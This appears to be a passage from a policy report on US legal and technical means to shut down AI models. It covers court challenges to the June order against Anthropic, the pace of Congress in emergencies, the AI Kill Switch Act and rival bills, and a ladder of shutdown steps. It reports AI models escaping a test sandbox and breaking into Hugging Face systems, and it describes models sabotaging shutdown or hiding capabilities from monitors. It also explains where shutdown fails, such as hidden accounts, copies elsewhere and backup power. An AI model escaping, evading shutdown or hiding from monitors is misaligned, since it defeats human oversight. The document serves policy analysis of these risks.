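Courts accept that an order to one company can injure other people if the company responds predictably. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules for carmakers because selling more electric cars would obviously reduce fuel sales. The government could have argued with some force that an American customer with only American staff should blame Anthropic, since the order never forbade Anthropic to serve that customer. But Anthropic's decision to cut off everyone was just as predictable as the lost fuel sales, because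 it couldn't check nationality. Legion had an even stronger case because the order covered its Canadian developers.

A customer with standing still needs a law that lets it challenge the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted export controls from most of that act, so the government would probably have asked the judge to dismiss that claim first.

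### What a judge weighs in the first week

To have an order suspended immediately, a plaintiff must usually show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favor suspension. When the government is the defendant, courts treat the balance of harms and the public interest as one question. An appeals court deciding whether to pause a lower court's ruling considers much the same factors.

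Lost revenue doesn't normally count as irreparable harm, because a court can award money later. It may count if the loss threatens to destroy the business, or if the government's legal immunity means the money can never be recovered. Legion's lawyers plainly had this in mind when they called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (quoted in The Next Web).

Judges applied the test differently in Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon. Lin suspended the blacklisting 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, which probably weakened its claim that the danger was urgent. In August, Lin refused the government's request to delay her final order by a week, noting that it had complied with her earlier order for five months and had identified no harm. In Washington, the appeals judges agreed that Anthropic would probably "suffer some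 irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they put the military's wartime needs first.

A case over an AI shutdown would probably follow the Washington pattern at first. If officials said under oath that someone was using a model to attack water systems, few judges would order the model restored before hearing the evidence, even if the statute gave doubtful authority for the shutdown. The developer's chances would improve if the attacks had stopped or the flaw turned out to be minor.

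### Whom a victory covers

Until 2025, a judge who found a federal policy unlawful could often forbid officials to apply it to anyone. Challengers liked these universal injunctions because they needed only one sympathetic judge. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal judges probably lack the power to issue them. A judge may order only what gives the plaintiffs complete relief, though that order may also help other people.

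This would hardly matter if the developer sued, because Anthropic runs its models for everyone, and an injunction protecting Anthropic would bring them back for everyone. But it would matter a great deal if only a customer sued. If Legion had won an injunction, for example, the judge might have ordered the government to let Anthropic serve Legion's Canadians, while every other foreigner stayed cut off.

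After *CASA*, customers can still get around the problem by bringing a class action on behalf of all users or by asking a judge to vacate the order, which cancels it outright. The Massachusetts judge has vacated the wind halt since that ruling, but the justices expressly left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows judges to vacate orders. Legion asked the judge to vacate, but a judge who read the export exemption as ruling out the Act would have needed to find that power elsewhere. A class action therefore looks safer for challenging export-control letters, although a judge needs time to decide whether the users qualify as a class.

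### When the order disappears first

A federal court can't decide a case that no longer affects anyone. If officials withdraw an order, they will usually call the lawsuit moot and ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge should refuse unless it is "absolutely clear" that the officials won't do the same thing again. Otherwise the government could avoid every ruling by withdrawing the order just beforehand and then reissuing it.

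Whether a suit survives after the government reverses its action depends largely on what officials promise. *Visa Suit Tossed After DHS Restored Students' Status* (Clough, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a student's suit over his cancelled visa status after the government restored it and indicated that it had no plans to repeat the cancellations. Lutnick made no such promise when he lifted the Anthropic order.

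A company can still claim compensation after an emergency order is withdrawn, because the loss has already happened. But it normally has to treat the order as valid and argue only that the government must pay for the loss. A lawsuit over a three-week shutdown could therefore take years without deciding whether officials had the power to order it.

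## Whether legislatures can act in time, and the shutdown laws now proposed

Lawsuits over short shutdowns tend to end without a ruling, so people who want clear rules for switching off AI mostly look to Congress. Congress has several times passed a major law within about two weeks of a disaster, but most of those laws provided money or gave officials more power, and officials had already carried out most of the shutdowns under older laws. A shutdown law for AI would therefore probably have to be in force before the emergency. Members of Congress have proposed four such laws and California is considering its own, but none is close to passing.

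### How fast Congress moves after a disaster

| Crisis | Law | Days until the president signed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Authorization for Use of Military Force | 7 | Let the president use force against those responsible |
| | Airline rescue | 11 | Up to $5 billion in cash and $10 billion in loan guarantees |
| | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 | Wider surveillance and police powers |
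| | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 69 | Put the federal government in charge of airport screening |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 15, 2008 | Bank rescue | 18 | $700 billion to buy troubled assets |
| Covid-19 emergency, declared March 13, 2020 | CARES Act | 14 | About $2 trillion in aid |

The fastest of these laws passed almost unanimously. Three days after the 2001 attacks, the Senate authorized military force by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. The CARES Act passed the Senate 96 to 0.

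Disagreement slowed Congress even when everyone accepted that there was an emergency. The House rejected the bank rescue by 228 votes to 205 on September 29, 2008, and passed a revised version four days later, after share prices had plunged. The Senate passed the aviation security bill 100 to 0 in October 2001, but the House opposed making all airport screeners federal employees, and the two chambers took another five weeks to agree.

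In three past emergencies, officials ordered urgent shutdowns without waiting for new legislation. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft in American airspace to land. Congress addressed the airlines' lost income ten days later. In 2008, within four days of Lehman Brothers' failure, the Securities and Exchange Commission banned short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) in 799 financial companies. In March 2020, governors and mayors closed businesses, and Congress paid many of the people who lost work.

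Congress may be able to close an industry quickly, even though in past crises it has mostly spent money and left closures to officials. It spends in a crisis partly because only Congress can authorize the money, and it may have left closures to officials because they already had the power to order them. But closures meet more opposition than spending does. An order to withdraw an AI model would hurt its developer and every business built on the model, and all of them would know which members of Congress to lobby.

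### Quick laws that did close something

In 1933 a run on the banks produced the best American counterexample. Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country by proclamation on March 6, two days after taking office. He relied on a 1917 wartime law about trading with the enemy, which was a doubtful basis for closing domestic banks in peacetime. Congress met on March 9. The House debated the Emergency Banking Act for about 40 minutes, when few members had seen a printed copy, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. The act approved what he had already done, set terms for reopening the banks and extended the 1917 power to peacetime emergencies. (IEEPA descends from that power.)

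Congress approved Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 bank closure after the fact, but it might not do the same for a president who switched off a dangerous AI model on weak legal authority. Roosevelt had just won a landslide, his party controlled both chambers, and many states had already closed their banks. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, he also asked Congress to decide afterwards, and it did nothing.

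Other countries' legislatures have banned products or closed plants fairly quickly, again after ministers had moved first. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on March 15, 2019, New Zealand's government used a regulation to restrict sales of most military-style semi-automatic weapons within six days. Parliament banned the weapons on April 10 by 119 votes to 1. New Zealand's Parliament has one chamber, and no one can veto its bills as a president can, so little can stop a bill that the government and opposition both support.

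Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 11, 2011, is closer to the AI case, because officials shut down working machines that had not failed. Within a week the authorities had ordered the country's oldest reactors offline for three months under the existing atomic energy law. On June 30, 111 days after the accident, the Bundestag, the lower house, voted to close them permanently. RWE, which ran two of the reactors at Biblis, obeyed the three-month order and sued. In 2013, after the closure had become permanent, a court in Hesse found the order unlawful, partly because officials hadn't given the company a hearing.

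Congress has also passed a law against a single digital product, TikTok. Members introduced a bill on March 5, 2024, to force its sale, and Joe Biden signed a version of it 50 days later as part of a foreign aid package. That was quick for Congress, but Donald Trump had first tried to ban the app in August 2020, so the government had gone more than three and a half years without a law that worked.

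State legislatures face the same problem on a smaller scale. Under California's constitution, a committee normally can't act on a bill until 30 days after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the chamber vote to waive the wait. Most bills that take effect immediately need a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In March 2020 California's legislators took one day to approve up to $1.1 billion for the pandemic response, then recessed until May because it wasn't safe to meet. An attack on communications or electricity could also prevent them from meeting.

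### Congress's record at ending emergencies

Since *Chadha*, Congress has needed the president's signature or a veto-proof majority to end an emergency, and its record shows how much that matters.

Trump declared the border-wall emergency on February 15, 2019. The House voted to end it on February 26 by 245 votes to 182, and the Senate agreed on March 14 by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favor. Under the original National Emergencies Act, those votes would have ended the emergency after 27 days. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both chambers passed a second resolution that September, but Trump vetoed it too, and the Senate fell seven votes short of an override.

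The only resolution that had become law by early 2025 ended the Covid-19 emergency. Biden signed it on April 10, 2023. He had planned to end the emergency a month later anyway, so he had little reason to fight to keep the power.

The House can also block the fast track that the National Emergencies Act provides for resolutions to end an emergency, as it did over tariffs in 2025. On April 2, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. The fast track should have helped supporters get a vote in the House, but the House had already passed a rule that no remaining day of the session counted as a calendar day for such resolutions, so the deadline for a vote could not arrive that session. Republican leaders did the same for the worldwide tariffs. In October, the Senate passed three more resolutions, on the tariffs against Brazil, Canada and the rest of the world,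 and the House still didn't vote.

On February 10, 2026, an attempt to renew the block failed by three votes. The next day, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, which were by then a year old. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs nine days later, before Congress had stopped them.

A company under an open-ended shutdown order shouldn't expect Congress to end it. A majority of at least one chamber opposed the tariffs and the wall, and Trump kept both going. So it matters a great deal which limits Congress includes when it passes a shutdown law, because later majorities probably won't be able to add them while the president objects.

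### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. A July 13 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets out the shutdown power in more detail than the public descriptions of competing proposals do.

The secretary of homeland security would decide, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could order a company to act once a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

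- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

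Anything that happens in red-teaming, meaning adversarial testing in a controlled environment, or in "other structured testing" doesn't count.

Only the second kind of incident requires anyone to suffer harm. An order might be allowed if an agent changed its own safety restrictions without permission, even if it did no damage and then resumed normal operation. The company is protected by the requirement that the order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. An order could range from suspending one user's account to shutting down the whole system.

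In another respect the trigger is narrow, because an incident must already have occurred. The secretary couldn't act on a warning, however convincing. If government testers found that a public model would help people make a deadly virus, the draft would give the secretary no clear power until something had gone wrong outside a test. The draft probably wouldn't have supported the June order against Anthropic either, because Amazon's researchers had found the flaw by testing and nobody had shown any harm from it.

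The draft covers AI systems built with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must offer the technology to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The secretary would update these definitions every year. The draft would cover the biggest developers but not the mid-sized firm that Colgan and his co-authors imagined, which runs a modified model in a rented data center.

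Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary would also have to issue rules requiring companies to build tools in advance that could stop a model from running, cut off all users or suspend particular ones. These rules might be more useful than the emergency power itself, since a company can't obey a shutdown order without the tools to carry it out.

A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It would be in a better position there than under export controls because it could argue that an order was arbitrary, since the draft doesn't exempt the secretary's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act.

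Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Breaking the other rules could cost up to $2 million a day. Disobeying an emergency order for 18 days, the length of the Anthropic shutdown, could therefore cost up to $360 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, but there is no prison term.

The draft sets no time limit on an order and doesn't specify what a company must prove to get its model back. The secretary would have to report to Congress on every order but has no deadline for doing so.

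### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Framework (2026), a newsletter, names one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that it left a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Lieu's office said the models were loose for four days. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors described the hack as inadvertent and autonomous.

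OpenAI's first defense would be the exception for testing, since the models escaped during a test. This defense shouldn't succeed, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that is breaking into another company's servers has left that environment. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the test was still running until somebody ended it.

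The break-in would also have to fit one of the four categories. The reported damage seems well below $100 million, so the government would probably call the break-in a loss of control, a category that depends on the model's *goal*. If the models broke into Hugging Face to complete the task OpenAI had set them, OpenAI could say that it had intended the goal and only the method was wrong. The government would answer that nobody at OpenAI had intended the models to get into other companies' systems, and that the draft's examples include a model altering safety restrictions without permission. Most judges would probably agree with the government, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by mentioning unauthorized actions as well as unintended goals.

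The bill may not cover a model that hasn't been released. It applies only to companies that offer "such technology" to others and earn $500 million from it. If "such technology" means the particular model that misbehaved, an unreleased model falls outside the bill, because it has no customers and earns nothing.

The better reading is that the tests apply to the company. OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells, and the secretary can then act on any covered system it runs, since the definition of a covered system depends on the cost of computing and doesn't mention release. The phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" in another clause suggests that one company may have several covered technologies. On this reading, the bill would cover OpenAI's unreleased models but not those of a laboratory that had spent billions on training and hadn't sold anything yet.

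Even if every provision had applied, the order would probably have come too late, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the models were loose for four days. California already requires a report within 24 hours when somebody is in imminent danger. A federal emergency power needs a reporting deadline at least that short.

### The other federal proposals

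*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator |
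| Main approach | Order after an incident | Emergency orders, and government tests before a company uses or releases a model | Approval before release | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Not part of the bill | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Status on December 5, 2026 | Introduced July 23 | Discussion draft, released December 2 | Introduced December 3 | Revised in November |

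The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would go furthest. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would include civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike the Kill Switch Act, that wording would let officials act before the harm happened. It is also easier to interpret broadly, because people can disagree more easily about whether a danger is serious or immediate than about whether ten people have died.

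The SAFE AI Act also directly addresses the problem that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and officials could require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. During those 18 months, the commerce secretary could stop a model but would not have the evaluators meant to supply the evidence, which is roughly the situation that produced the June order.

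Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license to release an advanced model. Officials could then suspend the license, as the aviation regulator can. But it isn't clear that a release license would have stopped models that escaped from a test.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors. Going from discussion draft to bill took seven weeks, which the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on any issue. Obernolte has not formally supported Trahan's November revision, although she says they are still talking.

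Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's own draft bill. The government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies they evaluated could pay them.

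Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. He is right about practice, because in June the Commerce Department took down two models without proving that a catastrophe was imminent. His legal claim is weaker, since much of that order may have been illegal. Anthropic, the company subject to the order, has an obvious interest in a high threshold. But officials could still find a clear power to act on imminent catastrophes more useful than a broader power of doubtful legality.

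### California's recommendation

California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November, recommends a shutdown power that would require companies to obey an order before a court reviewed it. The Kill Switch Act works the same way. Any emergency power has to, because otherwise a developer might keep its model running for months before losing in court.

Legislators would have to write this recommendation into law. The new legislature first meets on December 7. Gavin Newsom, who ordered the work on a kill switch, leaves office in January, and his successor may not share his enthusiasm. A state law would also be hard to apply to customers and servers outside California, but the state could at least require companies based in San Francisco to build the switch.

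### Will Congress pass any of them?

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will die. Members will have to reintroduce the Kill Switch Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors haven't yet introduced it. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

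The political prospects are better than that record suggests. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. Five senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that reviewing advanced models "requires a statutory framework", one that would still let the government act quickly. Hashim and his colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A president who is already reviewing models might sign a law that gives those reviews a firmer legal basis, though he might also prefer to keep his discretion.

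Supporters of a broad AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and they disagree about which department should be in charge, whether companies need a license and who should do the testing. In 2001, a single disagreement like these, over who should employ airport screeners, delayed legislation by five weeks even though the country was still in shock. Such a law could pass in 2027, but it would be unwise to count on it. A short bill with only a duty to build shutdown tools and a brief emergency power would have a better chance.

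### Granting the power in advance

The main argument for legislating now is that it would save time in an emergency. If Congress waited for a disaster and then matched its fastest recent response, an AI agent would have at least a week to spread before the president signed a law. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* quotes Lieu as wanting the government to have "clear authority and process" beforehand. A statute that plainly covered AI models would also put a shutdown order in the strongest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power and make the major questions doctrine much less of a threat. Officials might act sooner if they were less worried about losing in court.

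The Kill Switch Act answers most of Klaassen and Frazier's objection, because it names who would give the order and what it could turn off. It is weaker on when an order would be justified. It would allow an order over a harmless loss of control, yet forbid one against a model that was about to help someone kill thousands of people. Congress could fix this by letting the secretary act on credible evidence of imminent and serious harm, whether or not an incident had occurred, and by requiring a written statement of that evidence within days. This trigger would still leave room for judgment, which is needed to cover dangers that Congress did not foresee.

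Abuse is harder to prevent through drafting. The president can fire the homeland security secretary, and a president feuding with a developer could probably find some incident to cite. The secretary must consult two other officials, but this is a weak safeguard because they also work for the president. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants mandatory disclosure, court review and congressional overrides whenever the government restricts a model. But after *Chadha* an override would have to be a law, which the president could veto, as happened when Congress voted to end the border-wall emergency.

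An expiry date would work better than a congressional override, because the president could veto an override but would need Congress to extend an expiring order. The 2010 cybersecurity bill had an expiry date, and the Kill Switch Act should have something similar. But 41 senators could then let a dangerous model back online by blocking the extension of a justified order. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a court extend the order instead, if officials proved that the danger remained.

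A new law also wouldn't automatically replace the old ones. The July 13 draft doesn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another is-informed letter, so an administration that couldn't meet the new conditions could go back to export controls. A company would then cite the steel seizure case and argue that the government had avoided the procedure Congress laid down. That argument would be much stronger if the law required officials to use the new procedure whenever they want to take an American company's model offline.

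## Whether an order would be given, kept in force and carried out

A shutdown law only permits officials to act. Someone still has to give the order, keep it in force while customers complain, and get it to the people who control the computers. Stopping a model is now technically easy if a cooperative developer hosts it, and the main doubt is whether a president would want to. Even a determined president might fail if other people hold copies.

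### The TikTok law that presidents didn't enforce

Emergency powers leave the decision to the president or to officials he can fire, so an order doesn't have to get past the veto points in Congress. But if the president relies on a technology, likes its makers or worries about annoying its users, nobody else can easily give the order.

The 2024 TikTok law should have avoided this problem, because it left the president little choice. It barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had sold the American business. Companies that disobeyed risked fines of $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The president could grant one 90-day extension, but only if he certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*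 on January 17, 2025.

That same day, Joe Biden's administration was already declining to enforce the law, according to Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025). TikTok still went offline for about half a day, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. But Donald Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, said he had "a warm spot" for it and suggested it had helped him win young voters. On his first day back in office, he told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He did not use the extension Congress had provided. Apple and Google restored the app in February, after the Justice Department assured them they would not face penalties. Trump kept renewing his instruction until a sale closed in January 2026.

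The buyers included Oracle, an American software company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled, and users kept the same app. In July, government lawyers concluded that officials could use TikTok at work again, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). An older law still bans government devices from carrying apps made by ByteDance or any company it owns, and Techdirt thinks a plain reading of that law covers the current app. The Justice Department has also asked a California judge to end a 2019 settlement over the app's collection of children's data. The judge would not end it on the department's request alone, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

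A president might still act in a real emergency. The government's case against TikTok was mostly about what China might do with it, and Trump may have thought the danger was small. He would find it much harder to justify leaving a model running after it had shut down hospitals. Even so, he suspended a mandatory law for a year after Congress had passed it and every justice had upheld it. The emergency powers that could apply to AI are all optional, so a president could decline to use them without suspending any law.

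Courts can't do much about a president who won't act. A judge can block an unlawful order, but courts rarely let anyone sue to make the executive enforce a law. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that states had no standing to demand more immigration arrests.

### When the government needs the model

The government may also depend on the model it has to switch off. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. In an emergency, officials would have only hours. They could exempt the government's own copies, but some of those might be as dangerous as the ones they were shutting down.

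Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* uses OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023 to argue that people might not shut down an AI even if they had the power to. The board had the formal authority to fire Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and did so. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors objected, and Altman was back within five days.

The comparison is loose because the board was removing an executive, not a dangerous model, and had barely explained why. Officials who could point to deaths would have a much stronger case. But a popular model has many more supporters than Altman had, including businesses that would stop working without it.

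Even officials with no reason to favor a company may hesitate if the evidence is incomplete. The Federal Aviation Administration took three days to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash, by which time other regulators had grounded it.

### Emergencies that outlast their causes

Presidents can also use emergency powers too readily and keep them for too long. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 national emergencies in force, the oldest of which Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. The requirement to renew emergencies each year has hardly helped, because presidents keep renewing them.

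The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists ten emergencies declared between 1979 and September 2001 that were still in force in June 2026. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but the government continued it afterwards. George W. Bush declared another in August 2001 to keep export controls in force when the statute behind them was about to expire. Congress passed a permanent replacement for that statute in 2018, but Trump renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

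Presidents are also declaring more emergencies. They averaged about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review, while Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term. Many earlier declarations imposed economic sanctions under IEEPA. Presidents used to be more careful with other emergency powers. Goitein counts only five declarations before 2019 that didn't involve IEEPA, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina.

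*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts presidential orders outside IEEPA that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies". In one year, Trump issued roughly as many as any earlier president in the data had issued in four or eight years. The count is crude because it treats a minor instruction to an agency the same as a major use of power. It also leaves out agencies' own emergency actions, so Diamond thinks it probably understates the increase. Diamond's clearest example of abuse is the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. Trump said the country was short of energy, yet his administration was blocking new wind farms.

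These figures are fairly consistent with the TikTok story. Most of the old emergencies restrict dealings with foreign governments, criminals or companies, so few Americans notice them, whereas TikTok had 170 million users who would have noticed a shutdown immediately. An order against a popular American model would therefore probably end too early rather than last for decades. An order against an obscure foreign model, or against a company the president disliked, could easily become permanent.

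### Was Anthropic singled out?

Critics suspect that dislike played a part in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" during their dispute over military use of Claude. Amazon, which reported the flaw, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The order came only ten days after Trump signed an executive order disclaiming any compulsory licensing of models. Rasser writes that an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his case for reform does not depend on that.

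The evidence suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. Researchers had found a real flaw, and the government lifted the order after 18 days, although a president who wanted to ruin Anthropic could have kept it in force longer.

A president who can choose whether to use a power can treat two companies differently on the same evidence, whatever the motive. Trump protected TikTok from a law that named it, while his commerce secretary used a general export rule against Anthropic. Under Rasser's proposal, every developer would go through the same review process. That would make favoritism easier to detect, but it wouldn't force a reluctant president to act.

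### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Trump has suggested that stopping a dangerous machine will be simple: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Axios points out that there is no single plug to pull, because powerful AI systems run across many computers. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University arrange the options as a ladder, from the most precise to the most disruptive:

| Step | Action | Who controls it | Why it might fail |
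|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem and monitor it | The developer or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the system or cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4 | Shut down the data center | The data center's operator | The operator refuses or can't respond, and a court order takes time |
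| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data center's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the system has computers abroad |

A government using the ladder would depend on private companies for the first four steps. In the Brown example of a modified hacking agent, the developer can't carry out step 3, so officials would have to find the data center and persuade its operator. The data center might be a small site that no regulator knows about.

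If the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and his co-authors think the realistic route is a court order. Courts can sometimes issue one quickly. In April 2011, without first hearing from the criminals who ran Coreflood, a network of infected computers, a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department take over the servers controlling it and send the infected computers a command to stop the malicious program. That case was easier because investigators already knew which servers they wanted and no legitimate business needed Coreflood. A judge would probably be more cautious about closing a data center that also held a hospital's records.

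### What electricity law allows

Colgan and his co-authors doubt that officials could cut the power both quickly and lawfully, even though this seems to be the one method that needs no cooperation from the AI industry. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (Heatmap, 2026) explains that lawmakers never planned for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site because of what its computers were doing to people thousands of miles away.

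In a war or an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections between electricity facilities and require companies to generate, deliver or transmit power as he thinks best. He can act without notice or a hearing. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, the Department of Energy used this power to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, even though state and federal regulators had already decided that the region didn't need it.

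The verbs in Section 202(c) are all about supplying electricity, and the causes of emergency it names are all problems with supply or demand, such as a lack of fuel or a sudden rise in demand. A court would therefore have good reason to doubt that the section applies when electricity is plentiful and the danger comes from software. A government lawyer could argue that a power to direct deliveries includes a power to direct them away from a data center, and the statute does cover emergencies with "other causes" besides shortages.

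Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, might apply instead if the AI system were attacking the grid itself, but not if it were attacking only hospitals. It lets the president declare a grid security emergency over a malicious electronic attack. The energy secretary can then issue orders, for 15 days at a time, requiring owners, operators and users of critical electrical equipment to take measures to protect the grid. The government would have to show that a data center was one of those users, and perhaps that an attack could be "malicious" when no person had intended it.

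Recent orders under Section 202(c) come close to disconnecting data centers, but their purpose is nearly the opposite of shutting them down. During a winter storm, the Department of Energy let PJM, the country's biggest grid operator, and Duke Energy make data centers use their backup generators. E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had complained that 35 gigawatts of backup generators were "just sitting there". The department allowed the same thing during heat waves in the summer of 2026, according to Spotlight PA (2026). PJM has since proposed a standing procedure for shortages, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*.

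These measures free up electricity for homes while the data centers keep computing. They would give utilities practice at disconnecting data centers from the grid, which might save time in an AI emergency, but data centers would also become more practiced at running without grid power.

### Backup power

The Brown paper cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. After a 2025 fire at an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers there ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

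Officials could try to stop fuel deliveries, but a site with full tanks could run for a day or more. They could also order the operator not to start its generators. But an operator willing to obey that order would presumably also obey one to turn off the computers, which would be quicker and could spare the other customers in the building. Cutting the grid connection is therefore most useful when the operator won't cooperate, which is also when the generators are most likely to start. To be sure of stopping the machines, officials would have to send people to the site.

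### Shutdown at each layer

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown describe shutdown tools that act on different layers of technology, from chips and networks up to the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions. Each layer has narrow and broad options. For example, network carriers can block a single address or cut connections between many.

The best order of steps may therefore differ from the Brown ladder. Disconnecting a few chips is physical, but it could disrupt far fewer people than withdrawing a model from all its users. Officials can choose the narrow option only if they know which chips are running the dangerous copy. Otherwise, they would have to choose a broader one and accept more damage to bystanders, or wait until they knew more.

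The Georgetown researchers compare these tools with the emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when instruments detect dangerous conditions. Such a system can act without a president's decision, but its designers have to decide in advance what counts as dangerous. Measuring temperature and pressure is much easier than detecting whether an AI agent is doing something its operator didn't intend.

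### A 35-second halt, and copies without a switch

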